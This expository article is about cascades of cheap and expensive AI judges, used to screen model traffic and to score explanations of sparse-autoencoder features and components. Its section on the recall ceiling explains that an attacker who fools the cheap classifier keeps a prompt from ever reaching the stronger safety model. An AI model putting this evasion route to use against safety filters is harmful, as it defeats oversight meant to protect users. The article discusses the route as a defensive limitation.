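# Cascades of cheap and expensive AI judges for auditing model internals

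## What a cascade of judges is and what it costs

A cascade of judges checks a very large number of items when a careful check of every one would cost too much. A cheap judge scores every item, and an expensive judge scores only the items that the cheap one passes on. A judge here is any automatic evaluator that gives an item a score or a verdict, such as a tiny classifier that does a few sums or a large language model that reasons about the item in writing. Computer vision researchers used cascades in the 1990s to find faces in photographs. AI developers now use them to screen requests to language models, and researchers who study the inside of those models use related methods to decide which of millions of internal parts to examine closely.

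### What there is to audit

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, has 64 layers and computes 5,120 numbers per token in each (Qwen Team, *Qwen-Scope*, 2026). That makes 327,680 numbers per token, and a long document has many thousands of tokens.

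The single numbers rarely mean much by themselves, so researchers look for features: directions in the space of activations that tend to respond to one kind of content, such as Chinese text. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation *x* it computes a list of feature strengths *f* and then a reconstruction *x̂*:

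f = σ(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + b′

Here *E* and *D* are learned matrices, and *b* and *b′* are learned offsets. The function σ sets nearly all the strengths to zero, and training pushes *x̂* towards *x*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. The Qwen dictionaries hold about 80,000 features per layer, or about 5.2 million over 64 layers. At most 50 or 100 features in each layer, depending on the version, are active on any one token.

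Other choices give different counts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for Google's open Gemma 3 models at three points in every layer, with sizes from about 16,000 features up to a million at a few selected layers. Two of those points are the outputs of the layer's components: attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. An auditor who wants to know which components produce a behaviour has to go through a long list of components as well.

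Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Even one conversation per user would produce more than a billion conversations a week.

Checking every feature is affordable with a weak judge but mostly not with a strong one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) estimated the price of having a language model score written explanations of 100,000 features. A simple yes-or-no method run on the open model Llama 70B came to $588, while a method that predicts the feature's strength token by token, run on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came to about $219,000. At those prices, one pass over the 5.2 million Qwen features would cost about $31,000 with the first method and about $11.5 million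 with the second. Each new model or dictionary would require another pass.

Checking conversations is an ongoing expense, and nearly all of the money would go on harmless traffic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that a checker as capable as the model it checks could double the cost.

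### Cascades, routers and filters

A cascade has two judges, called the cheap stage and the expensive stage. The cheap stage escalates an item by passing it to the expensive stage. The items it clears instead are called rejected items, because they are rejected as candidates for a closer look. Rejection has no effect on the people who sent the items.

The cheap stage usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score leads to escalation. A single threshold makes the cheap stage a one-sided filter that escalates what it flags and permanently clears everything else, so only the expensive stage can raise an alarm.

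A two-sided filter has two thresholds and settles clear cases in both directions. In the version defined by Kramár and colleagues, the cheap stage is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. If the probe's score is at or below a lower threshold τ₁, the system clears the prompt, and if the score is at or above an upper threshold τ₂, the system flags it. If the score falls between the two, a more expensive judge, a language model, reads the prompt and decides. The language model therefore reads only the doubtful cases, not the obvious attacks. The drawback is that a harmless prompt with a score at or above τ₂ becomes a false alarm without a second opinion.

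Unlike a cascade, a router picks one judge for each item before any judge has scored it, for instance by sending long texts to the strong model and short ones to the weak model. This saves the cost of running the cheap judge on items bound for the expensive one, but the router has to estimate an item's difficulty from surface features, whereas a cascade can use the cheap judge's score as evidence. The saving is negligible when the cheap judge costs almost nothing to run, as with a probe, which uses activations the model has already computed.

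### Measuring a judge

An item is bad if it is the kind of thing the audit is looking for, and harmless otherwise. A judge's recall is the share of bad items that it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are bad, which depends on the traffic and is the same for every judge. When the base rate is very low, even a small false positive rate makes false alarms outnumber real finds, because there are so many more harmless items than bad ones.

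Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds at once. The curve plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

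AUROC can be misleading for cascades. An auditor who can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 0.1% uses only the leftmost thousandth of the ROC plot. Catching nothing in that strip, rather than everything, lowers a judge's AUROC by at most 0.001. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues avoid the ordinary AUROC and space the false positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, which gives low rates more weight.

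### The cost formula

Every item pays for the cheap stage, and only escalated items pay for the expensive one:

total cost = cost of the cheap stage on all items + share escalated × cost of the expensive stage on all items

A cascade costs *c*₁ + *s* × *c*₂ per item, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the prices per item of the cheap and expensive judges and *s* is the share of items escalated. This is cheaper than using the expensive judge alone as long as *s* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂. If the cheap judge costs a thousandth as much as the expensive one, the cascade can escalate almost 99.9% of items and still save a little.

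The cheap stage escalates the bad items it flags and the harmless items it flags by mistake. When bad items are rare, they add little to the cost, which then depends almost entirely on the cheap stage's false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible part of real traffic, so their version of the formula counts only the share of harmless items that the cheap stage escalates.

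### The face detector of 2001

The word "cascade" and most of this arithmetic come from face detection. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, wanted to find faces in video at 15 frames per second on an ordinary computer of the time. Their program slides a small window over the image at many positions and sizes and checks each window for a face. Their test set had 507 faces in 75 million windows, a base rate of about 7 in a million.

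Almost every window shows only wall, sky or shirt, which takes little computation to recognize. The first stage of the detector compares the brightness of the eye region with that of the upper cheeks and the bridge of the nose. These two comparisons reject about 60% of the windows without a face and keep close to 100% of the faces. The remaining windows go to a second stage with five comparisons, then to stages with 20, 50, 100 and finally 200, for 32 stages in all. A rejection at any stage is final. The complete detector contains 4,297 comparisons, but the average window needed eight. At a setting that produced 422 false detections, the detector found 93.7% of the faces.

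Somebody had used two stages before. Viola and Jones credit Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, whose detector ran a fast, sloppy neural network over the image to pick out candidates for a slower, more accurate one, and that is already the two-judge cascade of today's audits. The longer chain made the design principle easier to see. If stage *i* detects a share *dᵢ* of the faces that reach it, and wrongly passes a share *fᵢ* of the other windows that reach it, then the whole cascade has

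detection rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ, false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ

Viola and Jones give the example of a face detector with ten stages, each with a 99% detection rate and a 30% false positive rate. Together, the stages detect 0.99¹⁰ of faces, about 90%, and wrongly flag 0.30¹⁰ of the other image windows, about 6 in a million. Judges that each wrongly flag three in ten harmless items can therefore be very accurate in sequence, provided each one almost never misses a real case. If the ten stages take equal compute, the average window goes through only about 1.4 of them, since 30% go on to stage two and 9% to stage three.

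The 99% and 30% rates apply only to the windows that reach a given stage. The non-faces that reach a late stage have already passed every earlier one, so a classifier with a 30% false positive rate on random windows would do worse on them. Viola and Jones therefore trained each later stage on the false alarms of the stages before it, and added comparisons until the stage met its target on held-out images. Two off-the-shelf judges have not been trained this way, so multiplying their published error rates gives the right answer only if they err independently of each other.

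Viola and Jones checked whether the saving reduced accuracy by testing a single classifier with 200 comparisons against a cascade of ten classifiers with 20 each. The cascade was about as accurate and nearly ten times faster.

### A million items, worked through

Suppose 100 of a million items are bad. The cheap stage is a one-sided filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and it costs 0.001 per item. The expensive stage has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, and it costs 1 per item. Suppose also that the two stages err independently, although real judges often make mistakes on the same items.

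The cheap stage runs on all 1,000,000 items, at a cost of 1,000. It flags 90 of the 100 bad items and 5% of the 999,900 harmless ones (49,995). The expensive stage then runs on these 50,085 items at a cost of 50,085, which brings the total to 51,085. It catches 95% of the 90 bad items, or 85.5 on average, and flags 0.1% of the 49,995 harmless ones, or about 50.

| Arrangement | Cost | Bad items caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
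|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge alone | 1,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| Expensive judge alone | 1,000,000 | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Cascade | 51,085 | 85.5 | 50 | 63% |

The cascade costs about a twentieth as much as the expensive judge alone, but it misses nine or ten bad items that the expensive judge would have caught. It also raises far fewer false alarms, because both judges must flag a harmless item before it is reported. For a team of human reviewers who must read every alarm, the drop from 1,000 to 50 may matter more than the saving in compute. Cunningham and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect with real classifiers. Some two-stage systems slightly outperformed their own stronger stage, which they attributed to uncorrelated errors.

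Nearly all the cost comes from running the expensive judge on harmless items that the cheap judge flagged by mistake. Halving the cheap judge's false positive rate would save about 25,000, while halving its price would save only 500, so paying somewhat more for a cheap judge with fewer false positives can easily lower the total cost.

Each threshold for the cheap stage gives a different cascade. Suppose a looser threshold raises the cheap stage's recall to 99% and its false positive rate to 20%. The total cost rises to about 201,000, and the cascade catches about 94 bad items. The strict cascade cost roughly 600 per bad item caught, while each of the 8.55 extra items costs about 17,500. Running the expensive judge on everything would catch roughly one more bad item for another 799,000, and would raise 800 more false alarms.

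On a plot of accuracy against spending, the upper edge of these points is the cost-accuracy frontier, which shows the best accuracy reachable at each level of spending. An arrangement below the frontier is a poor choice because another arrangement is more accurate for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues trace such a curve for each candidate cheap stage by varying the share of items it escalates while keeping the expensive stage fixed.

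The frontier depends on how accuracy is defined. In the table, the cascade has lower recall than the expensive judge but fewer false alarms, and which matters more depends on the purpose of the audit. Kramár and colleagues combine both into one weighted error rate that counts false positives most heavily. An auditor looking for a rare and catastrophic fault would want to count missed faults most heavily instead, and might find a different arrangement on the frontier.

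### The recall ceiling

A one-sided cascade can never have higher recall than its cheap stage. It catches a bad item only if both judges flag it, so it can't catch any that the cheap stage didn't escalate. This is true for any expensive judge, whether or not the two judges' errors are independent. In the example, even a perfect expensive stage would catch only 90 of the 100 bad items, because the cheap stage doesn't escalate the other ten.

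When Viola and Jones plotted their detector's performance, they found that the earlier stages limited how many faces it could catch. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001), their conference paper, reports that loosening the last stage raises detection only up to a point. A last stage that accepts everything is the same as no last stage, so neither the detection rate nor the false positive rate can exceed that of the remaining cascade. To catch more faces, they had to loosen the second-to-last stage too. They therefore treated the share of faces lost by the early filter as its key measure.

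A two-sided filter can have higher recall than the probe used alone with a single threshold between τ₁ and τ₂, because the language model can catch bad items that the probe would have narrowly cleared. But the filter still misses every bad item that scores at or below τ₁, so its recall cannot exceed the share of bad items that score above τ₁.

The ceiling is also an average over the bad items the developers tested on, while attackers choose items that are likely to get past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if an attacker can get the weak model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the strong model will never receive it. A 90% recall measured on last month's attacks is little guide to how well the cascade will catch such an attacker, and spending more on the expensive judge doesn't help. The strong model also never judges the items the weak model screens out,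 so the cascade's own records can't show how many of them were bad, and someone has to measure that loss separately.

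## Scoring written explanations of millions of features

Every feature in a dictionary has a direction and an index number, but no written explanation. Researchers use two language models to write and score one. The first, the explainer, reads passages that activate the feature and writes a short explanation, such as "words for the edge of a river or lake". The second, the judge, uses the explanation to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The explanation's score is the accuracy of those predictions.

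An auditor with millions of features could use this score as the cheap stage of a cascade. Whether they should depends on what the score measures and why some features score low.

### Predicting every token

The method comes from OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied it to neurons, the single numbers inside a layer, before sparse autoencoders were in wide use. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each neuron of GPT-2 XL, an older model. It then simulated the neuron: given only the explanation and a passage, it predicted a strength from 0 to 10 for every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths *p* and the true activations *a*, with the sums running over all tokens of all test passages:

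r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

An invented feature responds to words for the edge of a river or lake. In "We tied the canoe to the bank", its strength is 8 on "bank" and 0 on the other six words. A judge that predicts 9 for "bank", 3 for "canoe" and 0 elsewhere gets a correlation of 0.94 between its predictions and the real strengths. If it swaps the 9 and the 3, the correlation drops to 0.17.

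Most neurons and features are inactive on most text, so a few random passages would usually contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore mixed random passages with those that activated the neuron most strongly. The predictions were still weak, and when Chen (2026) revisited 400 of these neurons in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, the mean correlation was 0.160.

High-scoring explanations were often wrong too. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons whose explanations GPT-4 had rated highest. When an explanation implied that its neuron would be active, the neuron was active only 64% of the time.

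### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to the much larger number of features in sparse autoencoders. Their pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B writes an explanation from them. This costs about $200 per million features.

The explanation depends on which passages the explainer is shown. For one feature, the passages with the strongest activations all concerned buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A broader sample also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the explanation written from it scored 0.95 on one of the tests below, compared with 0.80 for the narrower explanation. For another feature, the broad sample led the explainer to write a vague remark about prepositions, although the passages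 with the strongest activations were plainly about food.

To score the explanations, Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that a feature is inactive almost everywhere, so predicting whether it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. In detection, the judge reads a window of text and answers whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the judge reads a window with some words marked and answers whether all the marked words fit the explanation. In active windows, the marks show where the feature was active. In the others, the software chooses which words to mark.

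Here are both tests on the invented river's-edge feature:

| Window | Active on | Detection answer | Marked word | Fuzzing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We tied the canoe to the bank | bank | yes | bank | yes |
| Reeds lined the shore of the lake | shore | yes | shore | yes |
| He slipped at the water's edge | edge | yes | edge | yes |
| The river froze in January | nothing | yes (wrong) | froze | no |
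| She won by two votes | nothing | no | votes | no |
| Tickets go on sale on Friday | nothing | no | sale | no |

A common way to summarize such answers is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active windows that get a yes and the share of inactive windows that get a no. Guessing gives 0.5. Detection scores ½ × (3/3 + 2/3) = 0.83 here because the judge mistook a sentence about a river for one about its edge. Fuzzing scores 1 because the mark on "froze" makes the right answer clear.

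Real features show much larger gaps between scores. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B, the explanation described verbs that connect a subject with further information, usually in formal or descriptive writing. It scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognize a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but the explanation was too vague to pick out the sentences in which the feature was active. The explanation of a feature for web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires the judge to work out where in the address the feature is active.

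Both tests also score overly broad explanations too highly. Suppose a feature responds to "bank" only when the word means a riverbank, and the explanation is just "the word bank". Random windows rarely contain the word in any sense, so the judge would almost never make a mistake. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the inactive windows from similar features instead, which would reveal that the explanation is too broad.

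Fuzzing and detection take less compute than simulation and agree with human ratings about as well or better. When people rated 81 explanations against passages of text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. There is therefore little reason to use simulation for triage.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a small version of detection to compare whole dictionaries. For each feature, GPT-4o mini writes an explanation and then uses it to judge whether the feature is active in each of 14 windows: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two more sampled in proportion to their activation. The score is the share of correct answers. If the feature is inactive in all ten random windows, a judge that always answers no gets 10 of 14 right, or 71%, so a score of 0.75 is only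 slightly better than that. The benchmark samples 1,000 features from each dictionary and averages their scores. The average is enough to rank dictionaries, but an auditor would need a score for every feature, and a score based on 14 windows is noisy.

### What the tests cost

The cost of scoring depends on the test as well as the judge. In token-by-token simulation, the judge writes out a prediction for each token in turn. A cheaper variant gets all the predictions in one pass from the judge's internal probabilities, but companies that sell access to closed models generally do not provide those probabilities.

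Chen compared the cost estimates of Paulo and colleagues with the price of Jev, a commercial decision model. Decision models are fast and return probabilities over a fixed set of answers without writing text. All the prices assume 100 windows per feature.

| Test | Judge | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, token by token | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $219,100 |
| Simulation, one pass | Llama 70B | $3,600 |
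| Simulation, ten-level scale | Jev | $2,222 |
| Simulation, two-level scale | Jev | $931 |
| Fuzzing | Llama 70B | $676 |
| Detection | Llama 70B | $588 |
| Detection | Jev | $58 |

Jev is ten times cheaper than Llama 70B at detection, but less than four times cheaper at simulation, even on the two-level scale. The saving is smaller at simulation because Jev answers a separate question for each token, and every question repeats the scale's wording. With ten levels, this takes about 165 input tokens for each token scored. Using two levels instead of ten saves money, but Jev's mean correlation on the 400 GPT-2 XL neurons was 0.019 lower.

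Running detection on all 5.2 million Qwen features would cost about $3,000, at $58 per 100,000 features. Generating the explanations would cost about $1,000 at the rate Paulo and colleagues give, so an auditor could afford to repeat both steps for every new dictionary.

### Rules that never read the explanation

A high score supports an explanation only if the judge could not have scored as high without it. Chen checked this with rules based only on how the software assembled the test, not on the explanation or the text.

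The data come from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features, explanations and scores for many models. Chen randomly selected 500 features from a dictionary for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored fuzzing runs by language models. A typical run has 20 windows where the feature is active and five where it is not.

The flaw is that the software marks more tokens in inactive windows than in active ones, 3.6 on average against 1.9. In an active window, it marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's maximum. An inactive window has no such tokens, so the software marks random tokens instead, as many as the average number of active tokens in the active windows, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which the software doesn't mark in active windows.

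Chen's rule is to answer no when a window has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive windows, and yes otherwise. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the explanations.

The rule has an advantage because Chen supplies the number for each run. A second rule doesn't use that number, and labels a window "yes" if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked window in its run. Chen fixed this rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 against 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for the newer Gemma 2 model, the difference was too uncertain to show which did better. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the scoring code, which also reproduced the stored order of the windows in every run.

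These results don't show that the language models were counting marks. Chen tested that separately by giving the inactive windows the same numbers and positions of marks as active ones. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance level, but the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001, so Llama had evidently been getting its score some other way. The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash is less clear. It accepted active windows 24 percentage points less often when their central token had no mark, perhaps because it was responding to the position of the marks, or perhaps because those windows were harder.

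Simulation data can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia's windows for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and the strongest activation is nearly always on the ninth. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest, for every feature, gives a mean correlation of 0.732. In OpenAI's neuron data, someone who knew only which five passages came from the top of the range could predict 1 throughout those and 0 elsewhere and score 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160.

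To remove the position cue, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text at random offsets, for 49 features. Always guessing the middle token now gave a correlation of 0.003. Jev, rating each token on the ten-level scale, reached 0.331 when given the feature's own explanation and 0.013 when given another feature's. So Jev uses the explanations, and they contain information about the features. That information is limited, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for about 11% of the variance in the activations.

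The control with a shuffled explanation is cheap and should be routine, because some judges fail it. Llama 3.1 8B passed on the same windows, scoring 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one. Two open decision models failed on the GPT-2 XL neurons, where they did no better with the right explanation than with a wrong one. An auditor who chose either of them for its low price would have sorted features more or less at random.

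### Rankings and thresholds

Researchers mostly use these scores to rank dictionaries, explainers or features, and a cue that raises every score equally does not change the ranking. Chen does not show that any published ranking is wrong. On the 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's windows and on the natural windows had a rank correlation of 0.73. Using a test specified in advance, Chen found no sign that the position cue had reordered the features.

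This negative result is only mildly reassuring, because the test also came out negative when Chen planted a position cue. The planted cue raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so it is unclear how large a reordering the test could detect.

In a cascade, the level of the scores can matter as much as their order. Jev averaged 0.478 on Neuronpedia's windows and 0.331 on the natural ones. In a follow-up experiment, the length of the windows explained the gap, and centring them on the peak had almost no effect. With a threshold of 0.4, an average feature would pass on short windows and fail on long ones, even with the same explanation. An auditor who wants a fixed threshold therefore has to set it using labelled features scored in exactly the same way as the features being audited. Escalating a fixed share of features, such as the lowest-scoring fifth, depends only on the order of the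 scores.

### Explaining a feature by its effects

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test whether an explanation predicts where a feature is active, but some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. The text that activates it has no such simple description, and its detection score was 0.6, not far above guessing.

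Researchers devised intervention scoring for features like this. The explainer receives ten prompts and, for each, the next words that became more likely when the researchers strengthened the feature. It then summarizes what the feature promotes.

To score the summary, the researchers take 30 other prompts and cut each one off at the first token where the feature is active. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a multiple of the feature's direction added to its activations. (Activation patching, a related technique, swaps in an activation from another run instead.) A judge then computes how probable the explanation is as a description of each continuation. The score is the average gain:

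S = average of [log P(explanation | altered text) − log P(explanation | normal text)]

If "reputation" has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.001 after the normal text, that prompt contributes log 20, or about 3.

A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal intervention strength, which they measure by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities. At equal strength, real features scored higher than random directions, and features' own explanations scored higher than explanations taken from other features.

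In the layer examined most closely, near the end of the network, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Many features with low fuzzing scores had effects that the explainer could describe. This pattern did not hold in early layers, where intervention scores were consistently low, or in the last layer, which also showed little correlation.

An explanation can score well on text without correctly describing a neuron's causal effect. Huang and colleagues intervened on the neurons that GPT-4 had explained most confidently and found that these neurons had little or no causal influence through the concepts in their explanations.

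Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared interpretability and usefulness across 90 dictionaries for three models. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench test, and usefulness by how well strengthening a feature steered the model's writing towards a concept. The Kendall rank correlation was 0.298, which means that of two dictionaries picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. Selecting the features with the largest effect on the model's next-token probabilities improved steering a good deal, but the size of the improvement had no clear relation to interpretability. Because the study compares averages over dictionaries, it can't support firm conclusions about any single feature, but it doesn't support the idea that features with low text scores are unimportant to the model's behaviour.

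### What happens to low-scoring features

An auditor who keeps only the features with high-scoring explanations is using the scoring test as a one-sided filter. Some of the rejected features are no loss, because they respond to a jumble of unrelated things. Others have a clear pattern that the explainer missed, respond to something spread over more than 32 tokens, or can be understood only through their effects.

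In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) manually inspected 200 random features of a dictionary for Gemma 3 27B, along with Neuronpedia's explanations. For 155 features, the most strongly activating passages had no coherent pattern. For the other 45, the explanation was accurate in 23 cases and wrong in 22. A perfect filter on explanation quality would keep only 11.5% of the features and discard almost half of those with a recognizable pattern. The 155 may also include features like the reputation feature, since the inspection covered only activating text.

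Some features never activate in the sampled text, so the explainer has no examples to work from and there is no explanation to judge. In a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, and about 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, the share that was never active fell to 1%. For someone auditing for a reaction to a rare trigger phrase, missing features in this way matters more than the choice of judge.

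Existing pipelines use scores to sort features, but they pass on the wrong ones for an audit. Meng and colleagues needed clean examples to train a model that explains features directly from their directions, so they filtered Neuronpedia's explanations in two stages. The first stage tests each explanation on up to 12 passages and drops the poor ones. The second applies a stricter check to the rest, using eight passages. Qwen3-30B is the judge in both stages. This filtering suits their purpose because a training set loses little when it omits a difficult feature.

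Other researchers try to repair poor explanations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the announcement of the 2023 neuron work, reports higher scores after GPT-4 listed possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neuron responded. SAGE, a 2026 system that Meng and colleagues cite, has an agent propose, test and refine explanations in a loop. Paulo and colleagues suggest using a very cheap score to find bad explanations to refine. Their candidate score comes from a small model that measures the similarity between explanation and passage. It costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its rank correlation with human ratings was only 0.32.

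No pipeline in the work reviewed escalates low-scoring features to a stronger judge, although doing so would be affordable. Detection on 100,000 features costs $58 with Jev and $5,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running Jev on all of them and then repeating detection with Claude on the lowest-scoring fifth would add about $1,100 to the $58.

It is less certain that a stronger model would find better explanations for many low-scoring features. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the median fuzzing score was 0.75 for explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.76 for those by Llama 70B, and 0.75 for those by people. These medians cover features of all kinds, so low-scoring features might still gain more than the average feature. The best candidates are cases like the 22 in the hand inspection, where the passages show a pattern and the explanation gets it wrong. For the reputation feature, a stronger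 model would probably do no better with the same passages, and the expensive stage would have to intervene on the model being audited instead.

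## Fast estimates and exact tests of which components matter

Researchers who intervene on a model are also short of compute, and they have built a two-stage cascade that uses calculations instead of AI judges. The first stage quickly estimates how much each component contributes to a behaviour, and the second uses more compute to measure the contribution exactly. This example is useful here because, on a small enough model, researchers can measure every component and count the ones that the first stage missed.

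### The exact test

Activation patching, the exact test, needs two prompts that differ in one detail. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, an earlier paper than the one on Gemini's probes, use a prompt that gives the city as Barcelona and asks for the country, and a second prompt with Beijing in its place. The researcher runs the model on both and saves the activations. Then the researcher reruns the Barcelona prompt, overwrites one component's activation with its value from the Beijing run, and lets the later layers recompute. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the component matters. Its effect is

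I(n) = L(Barcelona run with n overwritten) − L(Barcelona run)

where *n* is a component at one token position and *L* is a score for the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the right answer.

Exact testing requires a separate rerun of the model for each component at each position. Testing every neuron in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens would take 2.7 billion reruns. Sparse autoencoder features need fewer because only the active ones have to be patched, but with 50 to 100 active per layer at each position, the Qwen dictionaries could still require 3 to 7 million reruns on a prompt of that length.

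### The fast estimate

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from a gradient. A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass then works back from the output and finds, for every internal number, how fast *L* would change if that number changed slightly. If *a* is a component's activation on the first prompt and *a′* its activation on the second, the estimate is

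Î(n) = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which treats the rest of the network as linear. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every component on a prompt pair, including all 2.7 billion in the Chinchilla example.

Kramár and colleagues sort the components by the size of the estimate, largest first, and run the exact test in that order. An estimate that is too high wastes only one rerun, so the errors that matter are false negatives, where a component's estimate is far too low.

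Poor estimates can still be useful. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied both methods to the connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects. Yet on two other tasks, picking the connections with the highest estimates was better than a slower search based on exact patching at finding the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. On the documentation task, using the estimates to discard most connections and then running the slower search on the rest worked better than using the estimates alone.

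Syed and colleagues also describe a case where the estimates fail completely. Some researchers score a patch by how far it moves the model's predictions from those of the unpatched run. Before any patch, that distance is at its minimum, zero, so its gradient is zero and so is every estimate.

### Saturated attention

The first of the two kinds of false negative that Kramár and colleagues found occurs in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from that token and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to 1. When one token has nearly all the weight, small changes to its key barely affect the weights, although a large change could affect them substantially.

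Suppose a token's lead over the others is *z*, its attention weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and *L* is four times that weight. Patching the key moves *z* from 6 to −2:

- The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, so the exact effect is 4 × (0.119 − 0.998), or −3.51.
- The slope of the weight at *z* = 6 is only 0.00247, so the estimate is 4 × 0.00247 × (−8), or −0.08.

The estimate is about 45 times too small. A component with a true effect of 0.5 and an accurate estimate would rank well above this one.

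The improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights with the new query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. In the example, multiplying the change in weight, −0.878, by the gradient with respect to the weight, 4, gives the correct −3.51. In a real network, the later layers still introduce some error. Recalculating the weights for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

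### Cancelling effects

A component can influence the output directly and also through later layers, and the two effects can have opposite signs. When they nearly cancel, a modest error in estimating one can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose the direct effect is 2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large in magnitude, at −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

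AtP\* deals with this by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. This step is called GradDrop. With *k* layers, and with Îⱼ as the estimate when layer *j* is blocked, the new estimate is

ĉ(n) = (|Î₁| + |Î₂| + … + |Îₖ|) / (k − 1)

Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 2.0. Blocking the component's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.02. These add up to 2.2, which divided by 11 gives 0.2. This tenfold rise from 0.02 is the intended result, because it moves the component up the list. The exact match with the true effect is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

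### How well the repairs work

Kramár and colleagues measured exact effects in open research models from the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters. On the city prompts, many of the attention components that the plain estimate missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Recalculating the weights produced most of the improvement.

GradDrop recovered the neurons with the largest misses. To check whether cancellation caused these misses, the researchers divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. Two of the three neurons they highlighted had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

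GradDrop adds a backward pass for every layer. It helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for a single prompt pair. Over many prompts, they recommend the attention repair alone for attention components and the plain estimate for neurons.

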